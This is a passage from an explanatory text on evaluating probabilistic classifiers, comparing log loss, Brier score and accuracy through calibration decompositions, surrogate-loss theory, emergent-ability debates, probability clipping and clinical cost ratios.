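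The table gives the expected log loss for four such classifiers, computed by numerical integration. The third column gives the probability that each classifier assigns to a positive case whose score is at the centre of its class. The true probability for that case is 0.881 when $a=2$ and 0.989 when $a=3$.

| $a$ | $b$ | Output at the centre | Error rate | Log loss | Calibration part | Separation part |
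|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.731 | 15.9% | 0.407 | 0.051 | 0.356 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.881 | 15.9% | 0.356 | 0 | 0.356 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.982 | 15.9% | 0.432 | 0.076 | 0.356 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.989 | 6.7% | 0.166 | 0 | 0.166 |

In this setting $b$ need not equal $a$, so training can improve calibration while separation gets worse, or the reverse. Berta and colleagues show in theory that this happens in logistic regression, a standard way of fitting such a classifier, when training penalises large weights. The penalty size that gives the best calibration differs from the one that gives the best separation. Temperature scaling calibrates the classifier perfectly only under the assumptions above. If one class is more common, or the centres don't lie symmetrically around zero, the correction also needs a constant added to the log-odds.

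### Always stating the base rate

A model can easily get a calibration part of zero and still be useless. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives an example with two equally large groups of cases, where the event has a probability of 0.9 in one group and 0.1 in the other. A model that outputs 0.5 for every case is perfectly calibrated, because the event happens half the time overall. But it cannot separate the two groups, and its AUC is 0.5, the same as random guessing.

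The model's Brier score is 0.25, all of it in the separation part. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado divide that part into the *grouping loss*, which comes from giving one output to cases with different true probabilities, and the loss that would remain even if the model output the true probability of each case. Here the grouping loss is 0.16 and the remainder is 0.09. For log loss, the total is 0.693, with a grouping loss of 0.368 and a remainder of 0.325. Recalibration can remove neither part, and only a model that uses the difference between the groups can remove the grouping loss.

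Shaker and Hüllermeier follow these amounts through three decision trees on a small artificial problem with known probabilities. The tree without any split always outputs the base rate of 0.5. The tree with one split outputs 0.8 and 0.2 where the actual frequencies are 0.75 and 0.25. The full tree splits until every leaf holds training cases of a single class, as the car tree did. (They sum the Brier score over both classes, so the figures here are half of theirs.)

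| Tree | Brier score | Calibration part | Grouping loss | Remainder | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 0.25 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.175 | 50% |
| One split | 0.19 | 0.0025 | 0.0125 | 0.175 | 25% |
| Full | 0.375 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.175 | 37.5% |

The full tree makes fewer errors than the base-rate tree and separates the classes slightly better, but its Brier score is much worse because it is badly calibrated. The tree with one split is a little miscalibrated but still clearly the best of the three. Choosing by calibration alone would favor the base-rate tree, which predicts the same probability for every case.

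Foster and Hart point to an even stronger reason not to test forecasters by calibration alone. Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can guarantee long-run calibration, whatever the weather does.

Ferrer and Ramos conclude that calibration measures are useful for repairing a model during development but should not be used to judge how good its probabilities are. For that they recommend the expected proper loss, divided by the loss of a model that always outputs the base rate. A calibrated model cannot score above 1, because its loss is only the separation part, which is the lowest loss that any relabelling of its outputs can reach, and giving every case the base rate is one such relabelling. A model that scores above 1 needs either recalibration or replacement. On the car data the forest scores 0.335/0.836 ≈ 0.40 and the tree about 3.6. After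 temperature scaling the tree scores about 0.45, so recalibration was enough.

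## In what sense log loss is smoother

Temperature scaling has to choose its $\beta$ by log loss, since every positive $\beta$ gives the same accuracy. When people call log loss the smoother score, they often mean this kind of difference, but "smoother" can describe how the loss changes with a stated probability, how the average loss changes with a model's weights, or how scores change as models grow. The claim is true in the first sense, true with a qualification in the second, and only sometimes true in the third.

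### Changing the stated probability

Take a patient who is ill, and let a model's probability of "ill" rise from 0.01 to 0.99.

| Probability of "ill" | 0/1 loss | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 4.605 |
| 0.49 | 1 | 0.713 |
| 0.51 | 0 | 0.673 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.010 |

As the predicted probability of the true class rises, the 0/1 loss drops from 1 to 0 at the threshold and is flat everywhere else. The log loss falls across the whole range, and changes by only 0.04 between 0.49 and 0.51.

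Log loss is continuous, but it can be steep. The slope of $-\ln p$ is $-1/p$, which is −2 at a probability of 0.5 and −100 at 0.01. The curve is much less steep as a function of the log-odds $t=\ln(p/(1-p))$, which a model normally computes before converting its output to a probability. For a patient who is ill, the loss is then $\ln(1+e^{-t})$, whose slope always lies between −1 and 0. *Deep learning* (2021) lists this function among the convex, 1-Lipschitz losses. 1-Lipschitz means that moving $t$ by some amount changes the loss by at most that amount.

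### Changing the model's weights

Training usually uses gradient descent. The program computes how the average loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The slope of the log loss has a very simple formula.

For a yes/no question with outcome $y$ (1 or 0), the derivative of the log loss with respect to $p$ is $(p-y)/(p(1-p))$. This is the earlier formula for the expected loss, with the outcome $y$ in place of the true probability. The model computes $p=1/(1+e^{-t})$, and the derivative of $p$ with respect to $t$ is $p(1-p)$. Multiplying the two gives

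$$\frac{d\ell}{dt}=p-y,$$

the stated probability minus the outcome. If $t$ is a weighted sum of features, the slope for the weight on feature $x_j$ is $(p-y)\,x_j$.

With more than two classes, a model computes one number $z_k$ (a logit) per class and sets $p_k=e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. If the true class is $y$, the log loss is $-z_y+\ln\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Its derivative with respect to $z_k$ is again the probability minus the outcome, which is $p_k-1$ for the true class and $p_k$ for every other class.

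The Brier score is also smooth, but its slope in $t$ is $2(p-y)\,p(1-p)$. If a model gives an ill patient a probability of 0.001, the slope is −0.999 for log loss and about −0.002 for the Brier score, so training on the Brier score hardly changes a model that is confidently wrong.

If we add the same constant $b$ to the log-odds of all five patients from the first section, of whom A, B and C are ill, the 0/1 loss has zero slope in $b$ except where it jumps.

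| $b$ | Probability for C (ill) | Probability for D (healthy) | Error rate | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.430 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.4 | 0.400 |
| 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.4 | 0.398 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.2 | 0.409 |

The error rate is exactly 0.2 for every $b$ between −1.39 and 0.41, because no patient crosses the threshold in that range. A program that starts at $b=0$ and uses the error rate to adjust $b$ therefore has no indication of which way to move. The slope of the average log loss at $b=0$ is the average of $p-y$ over the patients, which is −0.1, so a program that uses the log loss raises $b$. It stops near 0.63, where the log loss is lowest but the model makes two mistakes instead of one. The slope of the log loss thus gives the program a direction, but following it need not reduce the number of mistakes.

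The error rate changes in steps because it is computed by counting a finite number of cases. In the model with two bell curves, the error rate over the whole population, $\Phi(-a/2)$, is a smooth function of the alignment $a$. Raising $a$ from 2 to 2.1 lowers the error rate from 15.9% to 14.7%, and smaller changes in $a$ have proportionally smaller effects. A larger test set makes the steps finer, but it doesn't help gradient descent, because gradient descent adds up the slopes of the individual cases and each slope is still zero. The slope of the population's error rate depends on how many cases lie close to the boundary, which can't be determined from any single case.

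### Log loss as a stand-in for the error rate

Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, note that searching directly for the weights with the fewest mistakes on the training cases is computationally intractable for many kinds of model. Trainers usually turn instead to a *surrogate loss*, which is easier to minimise and which they hope will also bring down the error rate. If the log-odds are a weighted sum of features, the average log loss is a convex function of the weights, so any local minimum is also a global one. With neural networks, log loss is no longer convex in the weights, but its slopes are still useful. According to Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, practitioners train on log loss or squared error largely because these can be differentiated, and using the same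 functions to evaluate a finished model has a separate justification.

There are two mathematical reasons to trust log loss as a surrogate. The simpler one is an upper bound. If a model chooses the wrong class, the true class got a probability of at most 1/2, so that case has a log loss of at least $\ln 2\approx 0.693$. Therefore

$$\text{error rate}\le\frac{\text{average log loss}}{\ln 2}.$$

For the random forest on the car data, this gives an upper bound of 0.335/0.693 ≈ 0.48 on the error rate, which was actually 0.096. For the decision tree, the bound is 4.3, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 1. A very low log loss guarantees few mistakes, but the bound is too loose to show which of two models makes fewer.

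The stronger reason is a consistency theorem. Let $R$ be a model's expected error rate and $R^*$ the lowest that any function of the features can reach, and let $L$ and $L^*$ be the same two quantities for a surrogate loss. Bartlett and colleagues proved that if $L$ approaches $L^*$, then $R$ approaches $R^*$ for any data distribution, provided the surrogate is *classification-calibrated*. This means that whenever one class is more probable than the other, scoring a case on the wrong side of the threshold gives a strictly higher expected loss than the best score for that case. The condition does not concern whether stated probabilities match observed frequencies, which is the usual meaning of calibration.

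Minimizing the expected value of a convex loss puts the score on the correct side of the threshold, 0, if and only if the loss has a negative derivative there. Log loss meets this condition, with a slope of −1/2. Bartlett and colleagues construct a strictly convex, decreasing loss that does not. It falls like $e^{-2t}$ below 0 and like $e^{-t}$ above it, so it has a kink at 0. If the true probability of "yes" is 0.4, the score with the lowest expected loss is 0, when it should be on the "no" side.

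The theorem also has a version with numbers. Working out their formula for log loss gives

$$\psi(R-R^*)\le L-L^*,\qquad \psi(\theta)=\frac{1+\theta}{2}\ln(1+\theta)+\frac{1-\theta}{2}\ln(1-\theta)\ge\frac{\theta^2}{2},$$

so the excess error rate is at most $\sqrt{2(L-L^*)}$. A model whose log loss is within 0.005 of the optimum makes at most 10 percentage points more mistakes than the best possible classifier.

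The bound can't be improved much. If an event has a true probability of 0.6 and a model always states just under 0.5, the model's log loss is only 0.020 above the optimum, but it is wrong 60% of the time instead of 40%. The bound works in only one direction. A model that states 0.99 for the same event has a log loss 1.18 above the optimum but makes no extra mistakes.

*Convex Calibration Dimension for Multiclass Loss Matrices* (2014) extends this kind of guarantee to more than two classes and to losses other than 0/1.

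### When the model class is too narrow

In the theorem, $L^*$ is the lowest loss over practically all functions. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) restates the result with the minimum over the same set. But real models can compute only some functions, and if none of these has a loss close to $L^*$, the theorem's condition is never met.

Suppose that, of 100 patients, the 80 who are ill have a lab reading $x$ of 1 and the 20 who are healthy have a reading of 10. A model computes the log-odds of "ill" as $wx$, with a single weight $w$ and no constant. Both readings are positive, so the model calls everyone ill if $w$ is positive, with an error rate of 20%, and everyone healthy if $w$ is negative, with an error rate of 80%.

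At $w=0$ every stated probability is 0.5. The slope of the average log loss is the average of $(p-y)x$:

$$0.8\times(0.5-1)\times 1+0.2\times(0.5-0)\times 10=-0.4+1.0=0.6.$$

The slope is positive, so the loss falls as $w$ goes below zero. Because the loss is convex, its minimum is also below zero, at $w\approx-0.13$. The model that minimises log loss therefore classifies everyone as healthy and is wrong on 80 patients out of 100, although any positive weight would be wrong on only 20.

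The 20 healthy patients determine the sign of $w$ because their reading is ten times larger. With $w=1$ the model would give them log-odds of 10 in favour of "ill", at a log loss of about 10 each. Calling the ill patients healthy with a probability of 0.53 gives a log loss of only 0.76 each. More data wouldn't help, since the calculation already uses the exact proportions. The inequality above still holds, but the model's lowest log loss is 0.656 when the optimum is 0, and an excess that large allows almost any error rate. Adding a constant to the model solves the problem. The log-odds $5-x$ are 4 for the ill patients and −5 for the healthy ones, so the model classifies every patient correctly.

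Bartlett and colleagues split the excess loss into an estimation part, which comes from having limited data, and an approximation part, which comes from the limits of the model class. Only the estimation part shrinks as data accumulate.

### Sudden abilities in language models

Starting in 2022, researchers reported that large language models acquired some skills suddenly. Small models scored at chance on a task, and beyond a certain model size the score rose sharply. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the choice of score had probably created these jumps.

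Their argument starts from the fact that the log loss per token (a word or piece of a word) tends to fall smoothly as models grow. If the loss on each token of an answer is $\ell$, the probability of getting that token right is $e^{-\ell}$. An exact-match score counts an answer only if every token is right. If the tokens are independent, an answer of $n$ tokens is right with probability $e^{-n\ell}$. Suppose the loss halves each time the model grows tenfold:

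| Relative size | Log loss per token | One token right | 5 tokens right | 20 tokens right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.449 | 0.018 | 0.0000001 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.670 | 0.135 | 0.0003 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.819 | 0.368 | 0.018 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.905 | 0.607 | 0.135 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.951 | 0.779 | 0.368 |

On a test of 100 questions with 20-token answers, the two smallest models would almost certainly score zero, so the ability would seem to appear suddenly. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that tokens aren't independent. Multiple-choice accuracy can jump for a different reason, which is its threshold. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general mechanism as the probability that a gradually changing score passes a fixed cut-off.

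"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tests whether sudden jumps in ability come from the choice of score. Four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. As the models grew, accuracy jumped for answers of four or five digits, but the number of wrong tokens in the same outputs fell gradually. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, multiple-choice accuracy and exact match accounted for over 92% of the abilities that an earlier list had marked as sudden. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared when the Brier score replaced multiple-choice accuracy. The paper also produced a jump on purpose, in small networks that compress and reconstruct images, by counting only the images whose reconstruction error was below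 a cut-off.

Schaeffer and colleagues won an Outstanding Paper award at the machine learning conference NeurIPS for their work. They said that language models might still have sudden abilities, and that they objected to the cases claimed so far.

Later work found jumps and bends that remain even with a smooth score. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists modular arithmetic and naming chemical elements among the examples. It also questions the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect jumps, which divides the total improvement by a typical step. Four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get a value of only 85/10 = 8.5, below the cut-off for a sudden ability, even though the last step is a jump of 70 percentage points.

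Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models from scratch and plotted their scores against log loss on the training text rather than model size. On MMLU, an exam with four options per question, accuracy stayed near 25% until the loss fell to about 2.2, then rose as the loss fell further. The probability of the correct option changed slope at the same loss.

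The Brier score improved before that point, which looks like the steady progress that Schaeffer and colleagues predicted, but it never got better than 0.75, the score for giving each of the four options a probability of 1/4. The models were apparently learning to stop favouring options without reason, which improves calibration but not class separation. A smooth score can therefore improve without any progress on the task itself. However, a flat stretch followed by a gradual climb hardly counts as a sudden ability.

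Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, investigated randomness in training as the cause. Researchers usually train one model of each size, but Zhao and colleagues trained 200 small models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, varying only the random seed, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that had learned to handle longer numbers and one that hadn't. The share of successful models grew gradually with size, but with only one model of each size, performance could jump if one model failed and the next larger one succeeded.

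The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous error, the highest log loss on any token of the answer. They also took 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, reset their final layers to random values and trained them further on news text mixed with 10% MMLU questions. The log loss on MMLU again split into two groups, while the loss on the training text formed a single smooth hump. In some runs, groups appeared in log loss but not in accuracy. This is good evidence that a continuous score does not always remove a jump, though it comes from small models because training hundreds of large ones is too expensive.

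Log loss is a continuous function of the probabilities, so it can't introduce a jump, but it does jump if the probabilities themselves jump from one model to the next. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, though *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of such changes as contested.

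### Choosing when to observe an epidemic

The smoothness of log loss matters less when nobody needs its slope. *Optimal Bayesian Design for Model Discrimination via Classification* (Hainy, Price and colleagues, 2019) uses classifiers to plan an experiment. Four competing models describe how a disease spreads among 50 people. They differ in whether infected people infect others and whether there is a delay before someone counts as infected. An observer can count the infected only a few times within ten days, and the goal is to choose the times that make it easiest to tell which model is true.

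For each candidate set of observation times, the researchers simulated 5,000 epidemics from each model and trained a decision tree or a random forest to identify which model produced each simulated count. They judged the times by the classifier's expected loss, using either 0/1 loss or log loss. For comparison, they also estimated both losses with approximate Bayesian computation, an older simulation method. The search changed one observation time per step and kept any change that lowered the loss, so it needed no gradient. They then compared all the resulting designs by the error rate of a new random forest on fresh simulations.

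With two observations, the seven optimised designs had error rates between 0.512 and 0.525, against 0.617 for evenly spaced times and 0.75 for guessing. The choice of loss hardly affected the error rate. Under approximate Bayesian computation, 0/1 loss led to an error rate of 0.512 and log loss to 0.515. For trees scored on their own training data, the rates were 0.525 and 0.523.

Overfitting from scoring trees on their training data did more harm than the choice of loss, especially with more observations. With five observations, scoring trees by 0/1 loss on separate test data led to a design with an error rate of 0.512, while scoring them by the same loss on their training data led to one with 0.547. Scoring them on the training data by log loss instead gave 0.551.

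Hainy and colleagues argue for the 0/1 loss here because trees and forests estimate probabilities crudely, and a classifier only has to identify the most probable class to minimize the expected 0/1 loss. Suppose the true probabilities of the four epidemic models, given some data, are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and a tree outputs 1, 0, 0 and 0. Its expected 0/1 loss is 0.4, the same as for a classifier that knows the true probabilities, while its expected log loss is infinite. The argument fails if several classes are about equally probable for a large share of the data, because then a small error in the probabilities can change which class is estimated to be most probable.

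The experiment doesn't compare the two losses entirely fairly. Hainy and colleagues could estimate the log loss of trees and forests only on the training data, so only the comparisons for training-data trees and for approximate Bayesian computation are clean. They also judged the final designs mainly by error rate, but the probabilities of the true model, which they estimated separately for 200 simulated epidemics, were also very similar across the optimised designs.

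## What each score can and cannot see

People often call log loss more informative than 0/1 loss, and for a single yes/no case it is. Log loss reveals the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, and it also shows whether the model's choice was right (below ln 2 ≈ 0.693) or wrong (above it). The 0/1 loss shows only whether the choice was right. But researchers compare models by averages over many cases, and whether log loss is more informative there needs testing. In the epidemic study, the two scores led to almost equally good experiments.

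### One cost ratio or all of them

Suppose a doctor uses a model's predicted probability of illness to decide whom to treat. Let the loss be $c$ for an unnecessary treatment and $1-c$ for a missed illness, so that $c$ is the cost ratio. A doctor who trusts the model treats patients whose predicted probability is at least $c$. For example, the 10% threshold for ADNEX corresponds to a cost ratio of 0.1.

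The cost on one patient, $r_c(p,y)$, is $1-c$ if the patient is ill and $p$ is below $c$, $c$ if the patient is healthy and $p$ is at least $c$, and 0 otherwise. Flores and colleagues call its average over patients the regret, because perfect decisions would cost nothing. They use results that Shuford, Albert and Massengill published in 1966 and that Schervish later interpreted in terms of decisions:

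$$\text{0/1 loss}=2\,r_{1/2},\qquad \text{Brier score}=2\int_0^1 r_c\,dc,\qquad \text{log loss}=\int_0^1\frac{r_c}{c(1-c)}\,dc.$$

Accuracy therefore measures how good the decisions are for someone to whom both mistakes are equally bad. The Brier score is twice the average loss over all cost ratios, weighted equally. (The factor of 2 only changes the scale. The theorem in Flores and colleagues omits it, but their proof includes it.) Log loss also covers all cost ratios, but weights them by $1/(c(1-c))$, which is 4 at a cost ratio of 0.5, 11 at 0.1 and 101 at 0.01.

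The formulas are easy to derive. If a patient is ill and the model gave a probability of $p$, every doctor with a cost ratio above $p$ misses the illness, at a cost of $1-c$. So the Brier integral is

$$2\int_p^1(1-c)\,dc=(1-p)^2,$$

and in the log loss integral the factor $1-c$ cancels, which leaves

$$\int_p^1\frac{1}{c}\,dc=-\ln p.$$

Patient C in the first section was ill and got a probability of 0.3, so the squared error is $(1-0.3)^2 = 0.49$ and the log loss is $-\ln 0.3 \approx 1.204$, as in the table there. For a healthy patient given a probability $p$ of being ill, the squared error is $p^2$ and the log loss is $-\ln(1-p)$.

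The weight in the log loss formula makes sense when we group decisions by how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

| A miss is worse by a factor of | Cost ratio | Total weight, Brier score | Total weight, log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 0.5 to 0.091 | 0.409 | 2.30 |
| 10 to 100 | 0.091 to 0.0099 | 0.081 | 2.30 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 0.0099 to 0.0010 | 0.009 | 2.30 |

Log loss gives every tenfold step in the cost ratio the same weight, while the Brier score gives very little weight to decisions at extreme cost ratios. If a model gives an ill patient a 0.01 probability of illness, cost ratios between 0.01 and 0.1 account for half of the log loss of 4.605 but only 17% of the Brier score of 0.980.

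If one model has lower regret than another at every cost ratio, all three scores rank it higher. They can therefore rank two models in opposite orders only if each has lower regret than the other at some cost ratios.

The AUC fits into the same scheme, as David Hand showed in 2009. For a calibrated model, it falls linearly as the average regret rises, but that average weights cost ratios by the distribution of the model's outputs. If a model gives most patients a probability near 0.05, its AUC mostly reflects decisions at cost ratios near 0.05, and the AUC of a model with differently distributed outputs reflects different decisions. Hand objects, and Flores and colleagues agree, that the harm of missing a cancer does not depend on the distribution of a model's outputs.

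### How many test cases it takes to tell two models apart

Suppose every event has a probability of 0.8. Model A always assigns it 0.8 and model B always assigns it 0.6. Both therefore predict "yes" every time, so their 0/1 losses are identical on any test set. They lead to different decisions only at cost ratios between 0.6 and 0.8, and accuracy depends only on the decision at a cost ratio of 0.5.

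Log loss does separate them. When the event happens, B's loss is higher than A's by ln(0.8/0.6) ≈ 0.288, and when it doesn't, B's loss is lower by ln(0.4/0.2) ≈ 0.693. The mean gap is 0.8 × 0.288 − 0.2 × 0.693 ≈ 0.0915, and its standard deviation is (0.288 + 0.693) × √(0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 0.392. With $n$ cases the standard error is $0.392/\sqrt{n}$. The mean gap reaches 1.96 standard errors, the usual bar for statistical significance, when

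$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\times 0.392}{0.0915}\right)^2\approx 71.$$

With a test of that size, the observed gap still falls short of the threshold about half the time, because it is as likely to be below its mean as above it. Reaching the threshold 80% of the time takes about 145 cases.

The same calculation for other versions of B shows where the advantage of log loss ends.

| B always states | Cases needed with 0/1 loss | With the Brier score | With log loss |
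|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | no number is enough | 6,150 | 6,300 |
| 0.6 | no number is enough | 62 | 71 |
| 0.4 | 7 | 16 | 18 |

If B states 0.4, it chooses "no" and is usually wrong, and accuracy needs fewer cases than log loss to separate the two models. Accuracy ranks A first whenever the event happens in more than half of the test cases, while log loss does so only if it happens in more than 61%. The event's true frequency is 80%, so an unlucky sample is less likely to reverse the ranking under accuracy. Log loss is therefore more informative than accuracy when two models make the same choices with different probabilities, but it can be less informative when their choices differ. Log loss needs at least as many cases as the Brier score in all three rows. The normal approximation behind these case counts is rough for samples as small as 7.

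These models assign the same probability to every case. When the true probabilities vary, the results depend more on which cases end up in the test set. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, simulated patients whose true risks were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Forecasts equal to the true risks had a median Brier score of 0.167, and in 95% of samples of 300 patients the score lay between 0.144 and 0.190. Forecasts with random errors of up to 0.2 in either direction had a median of 0.179 and a 95% range of 0.156 to 0.203. These ranges overlap so much that you can't tell from the score on one sample of 300 which kind of forecast produced it. Scoring both forecasts on the same patients cancels most of this noise, and a couple of hundred patients are then enough to tell them apart.

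A score also doesn't show how hard the problem was. With another distribution of true risks, perfect forecasts in the simulation had a Brier score of 0.054 instead of 0.167. Hoessly starts with a correct forecast for a patient whose risk is 0.1. Changing only the forecast to 0.2 raises the expected Brier score by 0.01, while replacing the patient with one whose risk is 0.2, also correctly forecast, raises it by 0.07. A difference in scores between two hospitals may therefore reflect their patients more than their models. Log loss and accuracy have the same weakness. When the true risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, even a perfect model has a log loss of 0.5 and an accuracy of 0.75.

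### The probabilities of the other classes

With three or more classes, the log loss on a case no longer determines whether the choice was right. Suppose class 1 is the true class and two models give these probabilities:

| Probabilities for classes 1, 2, 3 | Choice | 0/1 loss | Log loss | Brier score (summed over classes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | class 1 | 0 | 0.916 | 0.54 |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0 | class 2 | 1 | 0.916 | 0.72 |

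Log loss depends only on the probability of the true class. That probability is 0.4 in both predictions, so log loss gives the right choice and the wrong one the same score. Grandini, Bagli and Visani (2020) give a similar example in *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* and count it as a drawback of cross-entropy. The Brier score uses all three probabilities, so it gives the two predictions different scores.

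The log loss on a single example sometimes determines whether the classifier's prediction is correct. If the true class has more than half of the probability, it is always the predicted class. If it has less than $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes, some other class must have more, so the prediction is wrong. With three classes, the log loss therefore leaves the result uncertain only between ln 2 ≈ 0.69 and ln 3 ≈ 1.10. With a thousand classes, that range is 0.69 to 6.91.

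Log loss scores a single case only by the probability given to the true class, but over many cases the probabilities of the other classes also count, because the true class varies from case to case. Suppose one model predicts 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for three classes, and a second predicts 0.4, 0.6 and 0. If the first model's probabilities are correct, its expected log loss is 1.089 and the second's is infinite, since class 3 occurs 30% of the time. If the second model's probabilities are correct, its expected log loss is 0.673 and the first's is 1.089. Ignoring the other classes in each case therefore matters for judging single answers and small test sets, and much less for large ones.

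Accuracy ignores far more than log loss does. Moskvichev and Sejdinovic (2025) point out in *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* that a classifier can achieve the highest possible accuracy by putting all its probability on whichever class is truly the most probable, yet have arbitrarily bad calibration.

A low log loss doesn't show that a classifier is well calibrated, because the low loss may come from accuracy. Moskvichev and Sejdinovic tested LeNet, an old image-recognition network, on pictures from ten equally common categories. It was clearly miscalibrated, but it had an accuracy of 72.7% and a log loss of 0.823. A classifier that always gives each category its base rate of 0.1 is perfectly calibrated, but its log loss is higher, at 2.303.

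### Mistakes made with certainty

Because log loss has no upper limit, a few cases can dominate the average. The car tree's log loss was finite only because of *clipping*, which raises every probability below some floor to that floor. A mistake made with certainty has a log loss of 34.5 with a floor of 10⁻¹⁵ and 6.9 with a floor of 0.001.

The probability floor can change which model ranks first. For example, two models might each classify the same 1,000 yes/no cases. Model X always gives its choice a probability of 0.95 and is right 950 times. Model Y gives its choice a probability of 0.98 in 996 cases and is right in 980 of them. In the other four, it gives its choice a probability of 1 and is wrong.

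| | Accuracy | Brier score | Log loss, floor 10⁻¹⁵ | Log loss, floor 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.95 | 0.048 | 0.199 | 0.199 |
| Model Y | 0.98 | 0.020 | 0.221 | 0.110 |

X ranks first with the lower floor, where the four mistakes Y made with certainty make up 63% of Y's total log loss, but Y ranks first by a wide margin with the higher floor. The order changes at a floor of about 2.5 × 10⁻¹³, and nothing about the models or the data gives a reason to prefer a floor on either side of that number.

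With a floor of 0.001 instead of scikit-learn's, the log loss of the decision tree for cars would fall from 3.00 to about 0.58. The tree would then beat a model that always predicts the class frequencies, but not the forest. The temperature scaling in the third section turned the tree's zeros into 0.028, which in effect set the floor from data.

*RCProb* (Obregon, 2026) shows how much this matters in practice. It compares two methods for condensing a large set of decision trees into a short list of if-then rules, each with class probabilities. The older method takes the probabilities from class frequencies in the training data, and nearly three quarters of its rules assign a probability of exactly 1. The newer method, also called RCProb, smooths the probabilities. Obregon tested both on 23 datasets, starting from random forests, with a probability floor of 10⁻¹⁵.

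| | Older method | RCProb |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 1.900 | 0.443 |
| Brier score (summed over classes) | 0.228 | 0.210 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.834 | 0.828 |

Macro-F1 measures how good the predicted classes are, giving every class equal weight. RCProb had lower log loss than the older method on 21 of the 23 datasets, but the differences in Brier score and macro-F1 weren't statistically significant. If the older method were certain and wrong on about 4% of the test cases, that alone would explain the gap in log loss. The older method is over-confident, so its lower rank on log loss is justified, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the floor set on predicted probabilities. Obregon also reports the Brier score because it has an upper limit and needs no floor.

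One can defend the infinite penalty. In the betting example from the second section, a gambler who puts all his money on rain has nothing left to bet with if the day is dry. Whether a classifier's mistakes are as irreversible depends on how people use it.

### Cost ratios that nobody has

For a yes/no question, clipping the probabilities limits the range of decisions that log loss covers. If the software raises every probability below 0.001 to 0.001 and lowers every one above 0.999 to 0.999, the result is the log loss integral taken only over cost ratios from 0.001 to 0.999, apart from a constant of about 0.001. With a floor of 10⁻¹⁵, the integral includes decisions in which a miss is up to a million billion times as bad as a false alarm. Few people face such decisions, so choosing the floor is partly a choice about which decisions should count.

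In a well-known objection to the Brier score, Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) argue in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* that the less useful of two tests can score better. In their example, 20% of patients have a disease that kills if doctors miss it but can be cured with a fairly harmless treatment. One test detects 50% of the ill and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy. A second test detects 95% of the ill but wrongly flags 50% of the healthy. Most doctors would want the second test. But if a positive result counts as a probability of 1 and a negative result as 0, the Brier score, where lower is better, equals the error rate, which is 0.14 for the first test and 0.41 for the second.

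When the probability assigned to each test result is the actual frequency of illness after that result, the gap in Brier score shrinks to 0.117 for the specific test against 0.139 for the sensitive one, but the order stays the same. Assel and colleagues didn't examine log loss, but it also ranks the specific test first with these probabilities, 0.393 to 0.418. Something similar happens with two models that have the same AUC, one that overestimates everyone's risk and one that underestimates it. The Brier score ranks the underestimating model first, 0.154 to 0.171, although overestimating is the safer error with this disease.

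If doctors follow the test result, the specific test has a regret of $0.1(1-c)+0.04c$, from the 10% of patients it misses and the 4% it wrongly flags. The sensitive test has a regret of $0.01(1-c)+0.4c$. The sensitive test is therefore better when $c<0.2$, and the specific test is better when $c>0.2$. The Brier score weights all values of $c$ equally, so 80% of its weight falls where the specific test is better.

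Assel and colleagues recommend *net benefit* instead, which uses a single threshold $c$. It is the share of patients who are ill and treated, minus $c/(1-c)$ times the share who are healthy and treated. At a threshold of 5%, where a miss counts as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, the sensitive test has a net benefit of 0.169 and the specific test 0.098. Treating everyone without testing has a net benefit of 0.158, which is better than using the specific test.

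Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, shows that net benefit is a rearranged expected cost and prefers to divide that cost by the cost of the best strategy that treats all patients alike. At a cost ratio of 0.05, that strategy is to treat everyone, which costs 0.04 per patient. The sensitive test costs 0.0295, or 0.74 times as much, and the specific test costs 0.097, or 2.4 times as much. A value above 1 means the test does more harm than good.

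Hoessly defends the Brier score by correctly pointing out that it measures how close forecasts are to the true probabilities, which is different from how useful they are to a clinician. But the two are related. The integral above shows that the Brier score also measures usefulness averaged over clinicians with all possible cost ratios, whereas the clinicians in this example all have cost ratios at one end of the range.

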